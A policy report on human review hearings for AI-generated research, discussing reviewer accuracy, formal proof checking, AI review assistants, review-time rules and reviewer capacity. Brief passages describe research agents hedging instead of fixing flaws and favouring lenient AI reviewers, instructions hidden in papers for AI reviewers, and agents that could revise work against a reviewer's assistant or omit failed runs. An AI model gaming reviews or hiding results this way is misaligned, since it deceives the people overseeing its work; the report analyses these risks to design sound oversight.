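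The earlier calculation of when a hearing is worth holding assumed that reviewers catch half of all harmful flaws. If they catch only 30 percent, the harm from an average flaw has to exceed about 170 times the cost of a hearing, instead of 100 times.

Thirty percent is only a starting guess for hearings. The *BMJ* reviewers had only the text and would not be held responsible for a patient's treatment, whereas a reviewer at a hearing would have the files, a fee and a legal duty. However, the planted errors were all detectable from the text, while an error in an agent's code might not show up in its report.

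Training and mentoring schemes for reviewers seem to have had little effect, and reviewers' performance has even declined over time, according to *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*. A structured form may be more useful. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test on 120 reports of randomised trials, in which early-career researchers who had trained with an online checklist spotted inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did. But the usual process may miss a lot, since reviewers in another study found only a fifth of such deficiencies, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*.

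A checklist can show whether a report describes how patients were assigned to treatments, but not whether the assignment was sensible or honest. It would still be useful at a hearing because it covers routine points and leaves the reviewer more time for the difficult ones.

### Reviewers who already know the question

The closest thing to an expert examination of AI-generated research is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study gave an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that the data given to a model built for tables has changed in character. The agent worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model usage and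 additional money for computing. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded what it wrote as they would a conference submission.

The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. David Africa, who reviewed the first, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model without success and then concluded that no such signal could work.

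These were faults of design and inference, which rerunning the code would not have revealed. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents had supplied a script that reproduced every result. Reviewers who spent a hearing mainly rerunning calculations would have confirmed the numbers in both papers and might have let them through.

The study is small, covering two questions and five runs. Two of the runs were pilots, and one was a check with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Developers have since released stronger models. A hearing is meant to catch a single serious fault in an otherwise good paper, which is harder than recognizing a poor one. The study doesn't show whether the same experts would notice such a fault, because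 both papers were poor throughout.

In any case, few hearings could find reviewers who, like these, had spent months on the same question. Ordinary conference review is much more erratic. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in 2014 and 2021 in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers.

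### Why people stop checking

Automation bias gets worse as machines improve. When a system is nearly always right, nearly every check finds nothing, so people check less and miss a disproportionate share of the rare errors. If one contribution in fifty has a harmful flaw, a reviewer who decides two a week will see a flawed one about twice a year. After five months of sound work, that reviewer will think it reasonable to skip rerunning the analysis.

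Fluent writing makes the problem worse. Naito cites research showing that people tend to judge text as true when it is easy to read, and language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

According to Naito, giving people explanations of an AI system's output has often failed to reduce automation bias. Labelling text as AI-generated makes readers rate it as less accurate whether or not it is true, so a label doesn't help a reviewer work out which parts to distrust. Naito covers this research only briefly, as background to a theoretical argument, and it is unclear how far it applies to specialists working with the models of late 2026.

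Changing the reviewer's task looks more promising than changing their attitude. If the law requires a recalculated number in the record, the reviewer has to open the data to get it. Seeded tests, which insert known flaws into a reviewer's normal work, would also make flaws more common and give reviewers a reason to keep looking. These suggestions are inferred from how the bias works and would need testing.

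### Proofs that a computer has checked

Machines can help reviewers most in mathematics, because a computer can check an entire proof. In Lean, a programming language for this purpose, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and the software confirms that every step follows. People still have to judge whether the theorem in the code is the theorem in the paper, because the software can't confirm that.

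In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) and acknowledged that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". It had considered one attempt likely to be correct but reassessed it after criticism from experts and others, according to *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026).

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, most of them produced by a model it had not released. It withdrew three manuscripts a day later. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and affected two others. OpenAI revised 14 more to fix other faults. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports the company's claim that an internal audit found the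 problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

The proof checker Lean is good at catching sign errors, but only about 42 percent of OpenAI's main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The article reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. A hearing system could sensibly follow the same order, handling formally checked proofs before assigning scarce specialists to the rest.

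Experts have so far given impressions rather than a count of errors. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory. He found only seven relevant and said just one had a formal proof.

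OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and Sutherland wants the company to publish the failures too. The failures matter less here than they would for the training-data experiment, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how many other attempts failed. But they would help a reviewer decide how far to trust an argument that nobody has formalised.

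Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. One mathematician tried reading the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin", according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A Lean proof can establish that such a result is true without anyone understanding why. That may be enough for a user who needs only the theorem, but it wouldn't satisfy a rule meant to keep the research understandable to people.

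#### Matching the code to the claim

The main theorem of HyperbolicObstruction, one of the 722 manuscripts, states that a certain two-dimensional geometric object exists. The formal version in Lean leaves out the two-dimensional condition, so the computer checked a weaker claim. OpenAI's own notes disclose the omission. In *MechAlign*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model compare the two versions with access to the whole project, and it wrongly reported that they matched.

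A mismatch between a theorem and its Lean version can make the Lean version trivial. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about random steps, each with an expected value of zero given everything known beforehand. An early Lean version also required each step to be known beforehand. Its proof passed the checker, but because the expected value of a known quantity is the quantity itself, the result applied only to sequences in which every step is zero.

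AI can help find these mismatches, but not reliably enough to work alone. Qiu and colleagues tested six models on 197 comparisons from 18 Lean projects. In 110 of them, the formal statement did not match the claim. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 percent correctly and got about 34 wrong. A reviewer who always answered "no match" would have scored 56 percent. The answer key is also uncertain, because Astra wrote the first version and a person ruled only on the cases where Astra was unsure. Astra's mistake on HyperbolicObstruction suggests that it may sometimes be wrong even when it is sure.

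Careful projects assign this comparison to people and record it separately. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a project that kept its final statements apart from the proofs and next to their mathematical sources, so that a reviewer could judge what the computer had to prove without reading the proofs. Mathematicians were involved from the design of the statements onwards. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes another project, in which an author of the original paper audited the main theorem and every definition it depends on with the team.

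Checking the definitions and statements that determine what a formal theorem means is much less work than reading its proof. In the HyperbolicObstruction project, which has 4,550 definitions and statements, Shen and colleagues' software picked out the 24 that fix the theorem's meaning. In a hearing on a formal proof, a reviewer who knows the field could concentrate on this short list and leave the rest to Lean.

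Formalising a paper can also expose errors in it. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that its developers ran on their own paper about neural causal models. The system proved 20 of the paper's 29 results and showed that two others, neither of them a main result, were false and beyond repair.

Most research can't be proved this way. Lean could check the algebra behind a drug trial's statistical test, but not whether the nurses recorded the right doses. Even in mathematics, a reviewer has to check whether a theorem's assumptions hold where it will be used. For example, a proof that an encryption scheme is secure doesn't apply to a product that generates its keys differently from the scheme in the proof.

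### AI assistants for reviewers

Outside mathematics, AI can still read a submission and list its weaknesses. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. All 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The system produced the AI reviews in less than a day for under $1 a paper, and OpenAI, a sponsor, covered the cost. The AI reviews gave no scores, and people made all the decisions.

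The organisers received 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the people who supervised them. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest gap, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in finding technical errors. But respondents also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own.

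Among reviewers and their supervisors, 46.6 percent agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49.4 percent agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. These figures are a good argument for using both AI and human reviewers. But they are the opinions of people who chose to respond, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers. Biswas and colleagues also planted errors in published papers. Their system found many more of them than a simpler AI reviewer did, but this test doesn't show how it compares with a human specialist.

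Only 13.8 percent of the reviewers and supervisors said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The rest may have resisted automation bias, or they may have ignored a useful warning. The figure may also be inaccurate, because people are poor judges of what influenced them.

AI reviewers often find a paper's most serious fault but don't identify it as the most serious. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents had AI tools review their drafts. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but buried them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of fixing the research. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. The agents' own review tool never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds, but both of the agents' papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the tool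 recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

AI reviewers are also easy to manipulate. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, without adding any science. AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. Some researchers have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. Conferences prohibit hidden instructions but not ordinary rewriting, and AI-generated research will usually have polished prose even without a rewrite.

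In the same study, average human scores predicted the conference's final decisions better than average AI scores did (0.822 against 0.710, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The comparison somewhat favours people, because the conference bases its decisions partly on human reviews. The AI reviewers' scores agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.49) far more than with human scores (0.15). This is more worrying for a hearing, because a second AI reviewer may do little more than repeat the first one's mistakes.

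A reviewer can still safely use an AI assistant to produce leads. The assistant should examine the data and code as well as the prose, since rewriting the prose doesn't correct a miscalculated error rate. The reviewer should check each lead and ignore any overall score. The submitter should not have access to the same assistant in the same configuration, because the submitter's agents could then revise the submission until the assistant found no more problems.

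### The errors a hearing can stop

A hearing should stop most errors that somebody can find by looking something up or redoing a calculation, provided the submitter hands over complete files. Examples include invented references, numbers that don't match the raw data, and test tasks that leaked into the training data. Reviewers now miss such errors largely because they lack the files or the time, and software can do much of the searching.

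A human hearing will stop some errors of design and reasoning. A specialist can often see that an agent chose unrepresentative data or drew too broad a conclusion from it. Some hearings will only get a reviewer from a neighbouring field, who will probably see less. Until somebody tests actual hearings with planted errors, a reasonable guess is that they catch three in ten errors of this kind.

A hearing will seldom stop an error when the evidence of it is missing or doesn't exist yet. If an agent's log omits 39 failed runs, the remaining run may look flawless. Reviewers also can't tell by reading whether an improvement in a small model carries over to one a thousand times larger, or whether a drug causes harm after two years. In such cases they can allow a smaller use first, such as a medium-sized training run or a short trial with few patients, and specify in advance what result would end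 it.

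## Setting and scoring review time

A reviewer who has all the files can still approve a contribution without reading them, or run out of time halfway through. A statute could address this by regulating how long reviewers spend. Regulators like this approach because hours are easy to count, but people can fake them, and even accurate hours show only that a reviewer had the chance to examine the contribution.

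### Four ways to count the hours

Suppose a reviewer opens a medium-tier contribution at nine on Monday morning and approves it 54 hours later, at three on Wednesday afternoon. She enters six hours in her log, but the review software records only three and a half hours of activity, such as opening files and rerunning code. Most contributions of this kind need six hours. This one has unusually long code and should take eight and a half, so her recorded activity is about 41 percent of the expected time.

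| Measure | What it can show | How people fake it |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, from opening to decision | The most time the reviewer could have spent | Leaving the file open, or waiting out a legal minimum |
| Logged time, as the reviewer reports it | What the reviewer will vouch for | Padding the log, or copying the expected figure into it |
| Active time, when the software records work | When the reviewer was using the files | Scrolling through pages unread, or running a script that clicks |
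| Relative time, which is active time divided by expected time | Whether the effort matched the difficulty | Faking activity, or getting the expected time lowered |

All four measures are better at revealing neglect than at proving care. Someone who approves a 90-page analysis four minutes after opening it can't have read it, and someone who logs more hours than have elapsed has filed a false log. But 54 elapsed hours could include careful study or no reading at all.

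Active time is the most informative of the raw measures, but it can understate review time as well as overstate it. The software records a reviewer as idle while they read a printout on the train or spend an hour at a whiteboard. If the regulator treats the software's figure as final, honest reviewers will soon learn to scroll while they think so that the time is counted.

### The limit on Pap smears

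American law already limits how fast people may examine Pap smears, slides of cervical cells that technicians screen for signs of cancer. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the limit to a November 1987 *Wall Street Journal* report on cut-rate laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Technicians in some of these "Pap mills" read four times as many specimens as medical experts recommended, and some companies paid them by the specimen (*Los Angeles Times*, "Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests"). Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

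The current regulation, as published by eCFR, the government's online code of federal rules, allows one person to screen at most 100 slides in 24 hours. The total includes slides at every laboratory where that person works, and the 100 must take at least an eight-hour workday. For people who screen for less than eight hours, the maximum is

hours spent examining slides × 100 ÷ 8.

The formula allows 12.5 slides an hour, or an average of 4.8 minutes each, so the limit for four hours of screening is 50 slides. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that a laboratory could breach the limit with one slide a year if someone screened it in four minutes.

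Because the rule sets an average over a shift, a screener can spend one minute on an easy slide and 15 on a hard one. A minimum of 4.8 minutes for every slide would waste time on the easy slide without helping with the hard one. The same reasoning supports a hearing rule that limits a reviewer's total load and lets the reviewer decide how to divide the time.

The regulation also requires a second qualified person to recheck at least 10 percent of the gynaecological cases that technicians call negative, before the laboratory reports the results. The sample is random but must include some patients at higher risk. The laboratory uses these rechecks, and comparisons with its supervisors' readings, to set a personal limit for each screener, which it reassesses at least every six months. In practice the personal limits have not differed much. Bredt estimated that 95 to 99 percent of screeners had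 the maximum.

In 2003 the FDA approved the first device that picks out the parts of a slide most likely to be abnormal, and allowed a screener to review up to 200 slides a day with it. Inspectors and laboratories then disagreed about what counted as a slide. CAP Today's *FDA guidance* (2010) gives the formula that settled the dispute. A full manual review counts as one slide, a review of only the fields the device selected counts as half, and a slide that gets both counts as one and a half. The daily total still can't exceed 100. A screener who looks at 100 slides on the device and then fully reviews 30 of them uses 80 of the day's 100 slides (70 × 0.5 + 30 × 1.5).

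This follows the actual work fairly closely, but a slide that looks odd uses three times as much of the allowance as one that the screener calls normal and puts aside. With an allowance of ten left at the end of the day, a screener could clear 20 slides quickly or give six a full review, and so may be tempted to call doubtful slides normal. Elsheikh (2012) presented a professional task force's advice that at least 15 percent of slides should get full manual review, which would reduce that temptation. To avoid creating a similar temptation, a hearing score should never penalise a reviewer for the extra hours that a doubt requires.

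The limit of 100 slides a day has little scientific basis. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' committee on the subject, told Paxton that officials chose the original figures "without any scientific backing". The task force recommends an average of no more than 70 slides a day, and at most seven hours of screening in an eight-hour shift. A commentary in CAP Today argues that higher screening rates cancel out the accuracy gained from imaging, and that 100 slides a day is too many for most screeners. But the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes to raise the state's limit for gynaecological slides from 80 to 100, apparently on condition that the screener spends a full eight hours examining slides, not just eight hours at work.

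Moriarty suggests a better way to set the speed limit. A laboratory would first decide what share of abnormal slides it must catch, then find how fast screeners can work while still catching that share, and make that speed the limit. Nobody can do this for research hearings yet, because nobody has measured how the share of flaws that reviewers catch varies with review time.

Moriarty credits the limits with part of the improvement in screening since 1988, and thinks they helped far more than proficiency tests did. She may be right, but this is one expert's impression, and much else changed over the same period. For example, federal officials closed ten cytology laboratories between 1992 and 1994, according to the CDC, the US public health agency.

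Compliance was also poor. Bredt said he had never seen a laboratory catch its own screeners going too fast. Staff checked that nobody had passed 100 slides but didn't divide each screener's count by the hours worked, so the breaches he found with a calculator came as a complete surprise. In a hearing system, software could do that division every time a reviewer signs.

### What patent examiners do with less time

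The US Patent and Trademark Office gives its examiners an expected number of hours for each application, based on the technology and the examiner's pay grade. In artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, they get 19.7 and 10.2.

Each promotion therefore cuts the time for the same kind of work, usually by 10 to 15 percent. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used these cuts to estimate what happens when reviewers have to hurry. They matched 1.4 million applications that the office had decided by July 2012 to about 9,000 examiners and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners should not have received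 better inventions.

As examiners rose from GS-7 to GS-14 and their allotted time per application roughly halved, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. The office as a whole granted 68 percent. Promoted examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and became less likely to reject an application as obvious, one of the slowest objections to prepare. Owners renewed the resulting patents less often, and later patents generally cited them less. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time per application as a GS-7 examiner, the overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points.

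The grant rate jumped at each promotion instead of climbing steadily with experience, and examiners became slightly stricter in the few years after reaching GS-14. Experience could therefore explain only some of the rise, by making examiners better at recognising what deserves a patent. Reduced supervision may account for part of the rise at the top, because the last two promotions also give examiners more power to sign decisions alone. It can't account for the rises at lower grades, where a senior colleague still checked everything.

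The estimate of invalid patents assumes that examiners who have enough time usually get the answer right, and nobody rechecked the applications one by one. The safer conclusion is that examiners with less time searched less and granted patents more often.

The patent system also leans towards approval in a way that a hearing need not. The law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who can't state a reason for rejection must grant it. At a hearing, the work can't go ahead without approval, so a reviewer who runs out of time should withhold it. But the submitter will be pressing for an answer, and approving will be easier than refusing unless both require equally detailed reasons. A hearing schedule should also not copy the cut in hours for senior staff. Experienced reviewers may well be faster, but the regulator should test that before giving them less time.

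### Reading speed and deadlines

Software research gives a more direct estimate of how fast people can read and still find mistakes. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed records from a training programme in which developers reviewed their own programs before testing them. Slower reviewers removed more of the defects, even after allowing for differences in ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, reviewers found more than half the defects in their code.

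These exercises were small, and their authors already knew what the code should do. A reviewer at a hearing has neither advantage and would probably need to go slower. Even at 200 lines an hour, 20 hours would cover only 4,000 lines, which an agent can write in a morning. A person can't read all the code behind a large contribution on any realistic schedule, so the hours have to go to the parts the claim depends on.

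Deadlines put pressure on reviewers to finish quickly. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, which in return aims to decide most applications by a set date. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals bunched in the two months before those dates. Drugs approved in that period were more likely than others to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive a new warning of serious risk. FDA staff disputed the data and the conclusion, and the researchers defended the finding.

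Even if the pattern is real, haste may not be the cause, because difficult applications may both take longer and turn out to be riskier. The dispute is a reason to be cautious about deadlines but not to abandon them, since a submitter needs to know when it will get an answer. The statute can let a reviewer extend the deadline once by giving a specific reason, such as an unfinished rerun, but it should never treat a missed deadline as an approval.

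### Adding up one person's hours

A regulator who adds up a person's hours may find an implausible total even when each entry looks reasonable. Fang and Gong (2017), in *Detecting Potential Overbilling in Medicare Reimbursement via Hours Worked*, applied this idea to doctors who bill Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. They multiplied the standard time for each service code by the number of times each doctor billed it in 2012 and 2013. About 2,300 doctors had billed for more than 100 hours a week, or about 3 percent of those who billed for at least 20 hours a week.

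A total like that justifies an audit but doesn't prove fraud. The standard times may be too long for a fast doctor, and assistants may have done work that the doctor billed. The economist Brett Matsumoto argued in a published comment that the billing data can overstate how many services a doctor performed. The test also misses a lot of overbilling. If a doctor does 30 hours of work and bills for 60, the total is still believable for someone busy, and the test counts only Medicare patients, who are just part of most doctors' practice.

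For hearings, the regulator could test review time by adding up either the hours that reviewers log or the hours that the approved contributions should have taken. With the first method, a total of 26 hours in one day would prove that a reviewer's log is false. But a reviewer could approve 40 medium-tier contributions in a week, accurately log one hour for each, and appear to have worked a normal week. At six hours each, those contributions should have taken 240 hours. The second method is more useful because the reviewer can't change the result by editing a log.

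Each reviewer's total review time has to be counted across all submitters, just as the cytology limit applies across laboratories. This requires one central register. Otherwise, a reviewer could approve a full week's work for each of three companies.

A submitter can defeat the test by spreading approvals over more people. Forty managers who each approve one medium-tier contribution a week without opening it would all have believable totals. The test would catch a doctor who signs insurance denials in seconds all day, but not someone who does so once a week.

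### Hours for the example laboratory

Suppose the regulator sets two hours for each sampled low-tier contribution, six hours for each medium-tier contribution, and 20 hours for each of three reviewers of a high-tier contribution, or 60 in total. Low-tier work outside the sample gets only a short signed statement. The division below follows the order in which a careful reviewer would examine the work. All the figures are guesses, to be replaced once data is available.

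| Task | Low tier, if sampled | Medium tier | High tier, each reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the claim and the proposed use | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Trace the main numbers to data and code | 0.75 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Check the sources | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Read the run log and rerun the weakest step | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Run a test that could refute the claim | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Question the team | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
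| Write the conclusions and reasons | 0.25 | 1 | 3 |
| Hours | 2 | 6 | 20 |

The high-tier total of 60 hours is more than the 45 auditor hours allowed for a comprehension audit in Bodkin and colleagues' pilot. Six hours for the medium tier seems barely enough, because a senior patent examiner gets more than that for a compound tool. The laboratory's 50 high-tier contributions would still take 3,000 reviewer hours a month, twice as many as its 250 medium-tier ones.

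The hours count only the reviewer's own work. If a rerun trains a small model overnight, the training time adds to the elapsed time but not to the reviewer's total.

A simple score for each approval is

score = active hours ÷ expected hours, up to a maximum of 1.

The maximum prevents long reviews from making up for very short ones. Suppose a reviewer approves one medium-tier contribution after 36 minutes and leaves another open until the software has counted 11.4 hours. The two ratios, 0.1 and 1.9, would average 1, but the maximum reduces the second to 1, so the average score is 0.55.

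High-tier reviewers should each get their own score, because 60 hours from one diligent person differs from 20 hours from each of three. Refusals should have no time score, because a reviewer who finds in half an hour that the test data leaked into the training data has done the job and should stop. A lazy reviewer could abuse this by refusing everything, but the duty to give specific reasons would make that hard to keep up.

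### Adjusting for difficulty

A single figure for each tier treats a 300-line change like a 30,000-line one. Naito proposes a formula that adjusts the expected load by counting features such as length, claims and references, so that nobody has to judge the content first. Each count is divided by the median for past submissions in the same field to give *x*, and the adjustment is the product

max(1, *x*₁)^*w*₁ × max(1, *x*₂)^*w*₂ × …

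where the weights *w* show how strongly each feature affects review time. In the opening example, the code was twice the median length and everything else was ordinary. With a weight of 0.5 for length, the factor is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, which turns six hours into eight and a half. If the contribution also had twice the usual number of claims, with the same weight, the factor would be 2 and the reviewer would get 12 hours. Because no term can fall below 1, a submitter can't offset a huge codebase by making very few claims.

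An institution would estimate the weights from its own records of review time. Patent offices already charge for extra claims and pages, and a study of more than 200,000 European applications found that those with more claims took longer to examine. But Naito acknowledges that nobody has validated such a combined score against actual review time in any of the fields he discusses. A more serious problem is that the records show how long reviewers took, not how long they should have taken. If reviewers have been skimming long submissions, the formula will underestimate the time a careful review takes. Estimating the weights only from reviews that caught a planted flaw would reduce this bias.

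Submitters will adjust their reports to whatever the formula counts. When the European Patent Office began charging for excess claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, and patent specifications have lengthened where extra length costs almost nothing. An agent asked to halve a report can do it in seconds by packing the argument more densely or moving half of the code into a shared library. A submitter might instead pad the report, which would give the reviewer more hours but spread them over pages that don't matter. The regulator should therefore count the code that runs to produce the result, wherever it is stored, and let the reviewer discard material that supports no claim.

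Novelty is harder to measure because there is nothing obvious to count. The simplest adjustment would add 50% to the expected hours when the method is new to the field or to the reviewer, raising the medium tier from six hours to nine. But a submitter who wants a quick decision will describe a new method as a small variation on an approved one. The regulator could instead measure how much of the code and data comes from approved work, but an agent can copy in approved modules that do nothing. A reviewer who wants less work also has a reason to deny that anything is new, because lowering the expected hours raises the score. The person who assigns the hearing should decide whether the method is new, and the reviewer should be able to ask for more time but not less.

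Machine checks could justify fewer hours, but only for the task the machine performed. If software has confirmed that every cited work exists, the reviewer still has to check whether the works support the sentences citing them, so the half hour for sources might fall to 15 minutes. A submitter could game this with irrelevant checks, such as 900 passing software tests that don't test the main claim, or a formal proof of a weaker theorem. Review time should not be reduced until a person has confirmed that the check bears on the claim. Given the doubts about image-assisted screening, it would be wiser at first to keep the total at six hours and spend the saved time on the test that could refute the claim.

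### Floor, cap, warning sign or target

Review time makes a bad target. The cytology regulation prohibits laboratories from using 100 slides as a performance target, yet Moriarty worried that they would treat it as "something to shoot for". Patent examiners have to meet expected hours, and they appear to do so partly by searching less. If a laboratory paid bonuses for reaching exactly six hours, reviewers would stretch simple reviews and cut difficult ones short.

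A minimum review time for each contribution is little better. An honest reviewer who finished a simple case early would have to wait for the time to pass, and a dishonest one could wait without reading anything. A minimum makes it harder for an employer to demand 40 approvals a week, but a cap on the reviewer's load achieves that without the waiting.

The binding rule should cap how much work anyone may assign to a reviewer. At 30 scheduled hours a week, for example, a reviewer could take five ordinary medium-tier contributions, or three high-tier ones every two weeks. Both the reviewer and the body that assigns the hearings should be responsible for keeping to the cap, because reviewers under pressure seldom set the pace themselves. The rule should not limit the hours a reviewer spends on a single contribution, but it should set a deadline that the reviewer can extend.

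Individual scores work best as warning signs. An approval that took less than a quarter of the expected active time, which is 90 minutes for an ordinary medium-tier contribution, could go automatically to a second reviewer before anyone acts on it. The first reviewer should face no penalty on that evidence alone, since they may have read a printout or be unusually skilled. Reviewers who know the threshold will learn to stay just above it, so the regulator also needs to recheck a random share of all approvals, much as laboratories recheck a tenth of their negative slides.

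Those rechecks would also provide the missing data for the schedule. Naito recommends plotting reviewers' error rates against their workload and keeping the load below the point where errors begin to rise. A regulator that doesn't yet have enough rechecks to draw that curve should start with generous hours and shorten them only where the results show that reviewers don't miss more flaws with less time.

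## Matching the number of hearings to the number of reviewers

Generous hours for each hearing are useful only if there are enough reviewers to work them. Let *V* be the number of contributions that need a hearing in a month, *L* the average reviewer hours each one needs, and *C* the hours that qualified reviewers have available that month. They can do all the work properly only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

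The left side of the inequality is the review load and the right side is the review capacity. When load exceeds capacity, either contributions wait or reviewers spend less time on each one. Naito, whose proposal for patent offices, courts and journals starts from this inequality, points out that hurried reviewers find fewer errors, so an institution may record fewer problems while letting more of them through.

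### How long spare capacity lasts

Suppose capacity stays fixed at *s* times today's load, and load grows by a fraction *g* each year. Load reaches capacity after *t* years, when (1 + *g*)^*t* = *s*. Taking logarithms gives

*t* = ln *s* ÷ ln(1 + *g*).

If capacity is 1.5 times load and load grows 30 percent a year, the spare capacity lasts about 1.5 years (0.405 ÷ 0.262). If load grows eightfold each year, it lasts about 2.3 months (0.405 ÷ 2.079 of a year).

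Naito also considers an institution that hires the same number of people every year. If *a* is the yearly increase as a share of the original capacity, load overtakes capacity when

(1 + *g*)^*t* = *s* × (1 + *a* × *t*).

He proves that this always happens eventually, however large *s* and *a* are, because the logarithm of the left side rises at a steady rate while the logarithm of the right side rises more and more slowly. Adding 15 percent of the original capacity each year extends the 1.5 years to 2.9 years, but the 2.3 months to only 2.5 months.

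Over long periods, slower growth helps more than hiring because it multiplies the remaining time, while extra staff only add to it. At 30 percent growth, each doubling of the staff adds another 2.6 years but takes twice as many recruits as the one before. To last ten years at that rate, the institution would need about nine times its original capacity, compared with less than three times at 15 percent. With so little spare capacity, though, one doubling of the staff adds more time than halving the growth rate, which adds only 1.4 years.

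Reviewer capacity can keep up with the load indefinitely only if it compounds at least as fast. Growth of 30 percent a year would be difficult because reviewers take years to train, and eightfold growth would be impossible.

### The example laboratory

The following load assumes that reviewers examine a random 5 percent of the laboratory's low-tier contributions and everything in the other two tiers.

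| Tier | Hearings a month | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Medium | 250 | 6 | 1,500 |
| High | 50 | 60 | 3,000 |
| All | 335 | | 4,570 |

If each reviewer can give 100 hours a month to hearings, the laboratory needs 46 reviewers. Thirty scheduled hours a week is about 130 a month, but leave, training and practising research without AI take up some of that. If volume rises eightfold with the same mix, the load is 36,560 hours a month and the laboratory needs 366 reviewers. These figures exclude the short signed statements on the other 665 low-tier contributions, which would occupy one more person at ten minutes each.

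A rich company could plausibly have a department of 46 reviewers but still have too few in particular fields. The inequality has to hold separately in every field, because a spare statistician can't take over a toxicology hearing. High-tier work alone needs 30 reviewers with no ties to the laboratory, and some specialities may have only a handful of such people.

### What is known about growth

Nobody appears to have counted finished contributions at a real laboratory, so the available figures are only indirect evidence. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude models led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. If finished contributions followed the same pattern, a rule covering only research done mostly by AI would have applied to fewer than 10 of every 1,000 contributions in February and 260 in August. The share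 can't keep growing at that rate, because it can rise less than fourfold before it reaches 100 percent. After that, the number of hearings can grow only as fast as research as a whole.

Anthropic's index rates how automated tasks are and doesn't count results. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories of varying breadth. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were, so the company's own models graded their own contribution. Anthropic also counted about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its busiest internal platform. If one agent in a thousand finished a contribution each day, they would produce about 900 a month, close to the example laboratory's invented 1,000.

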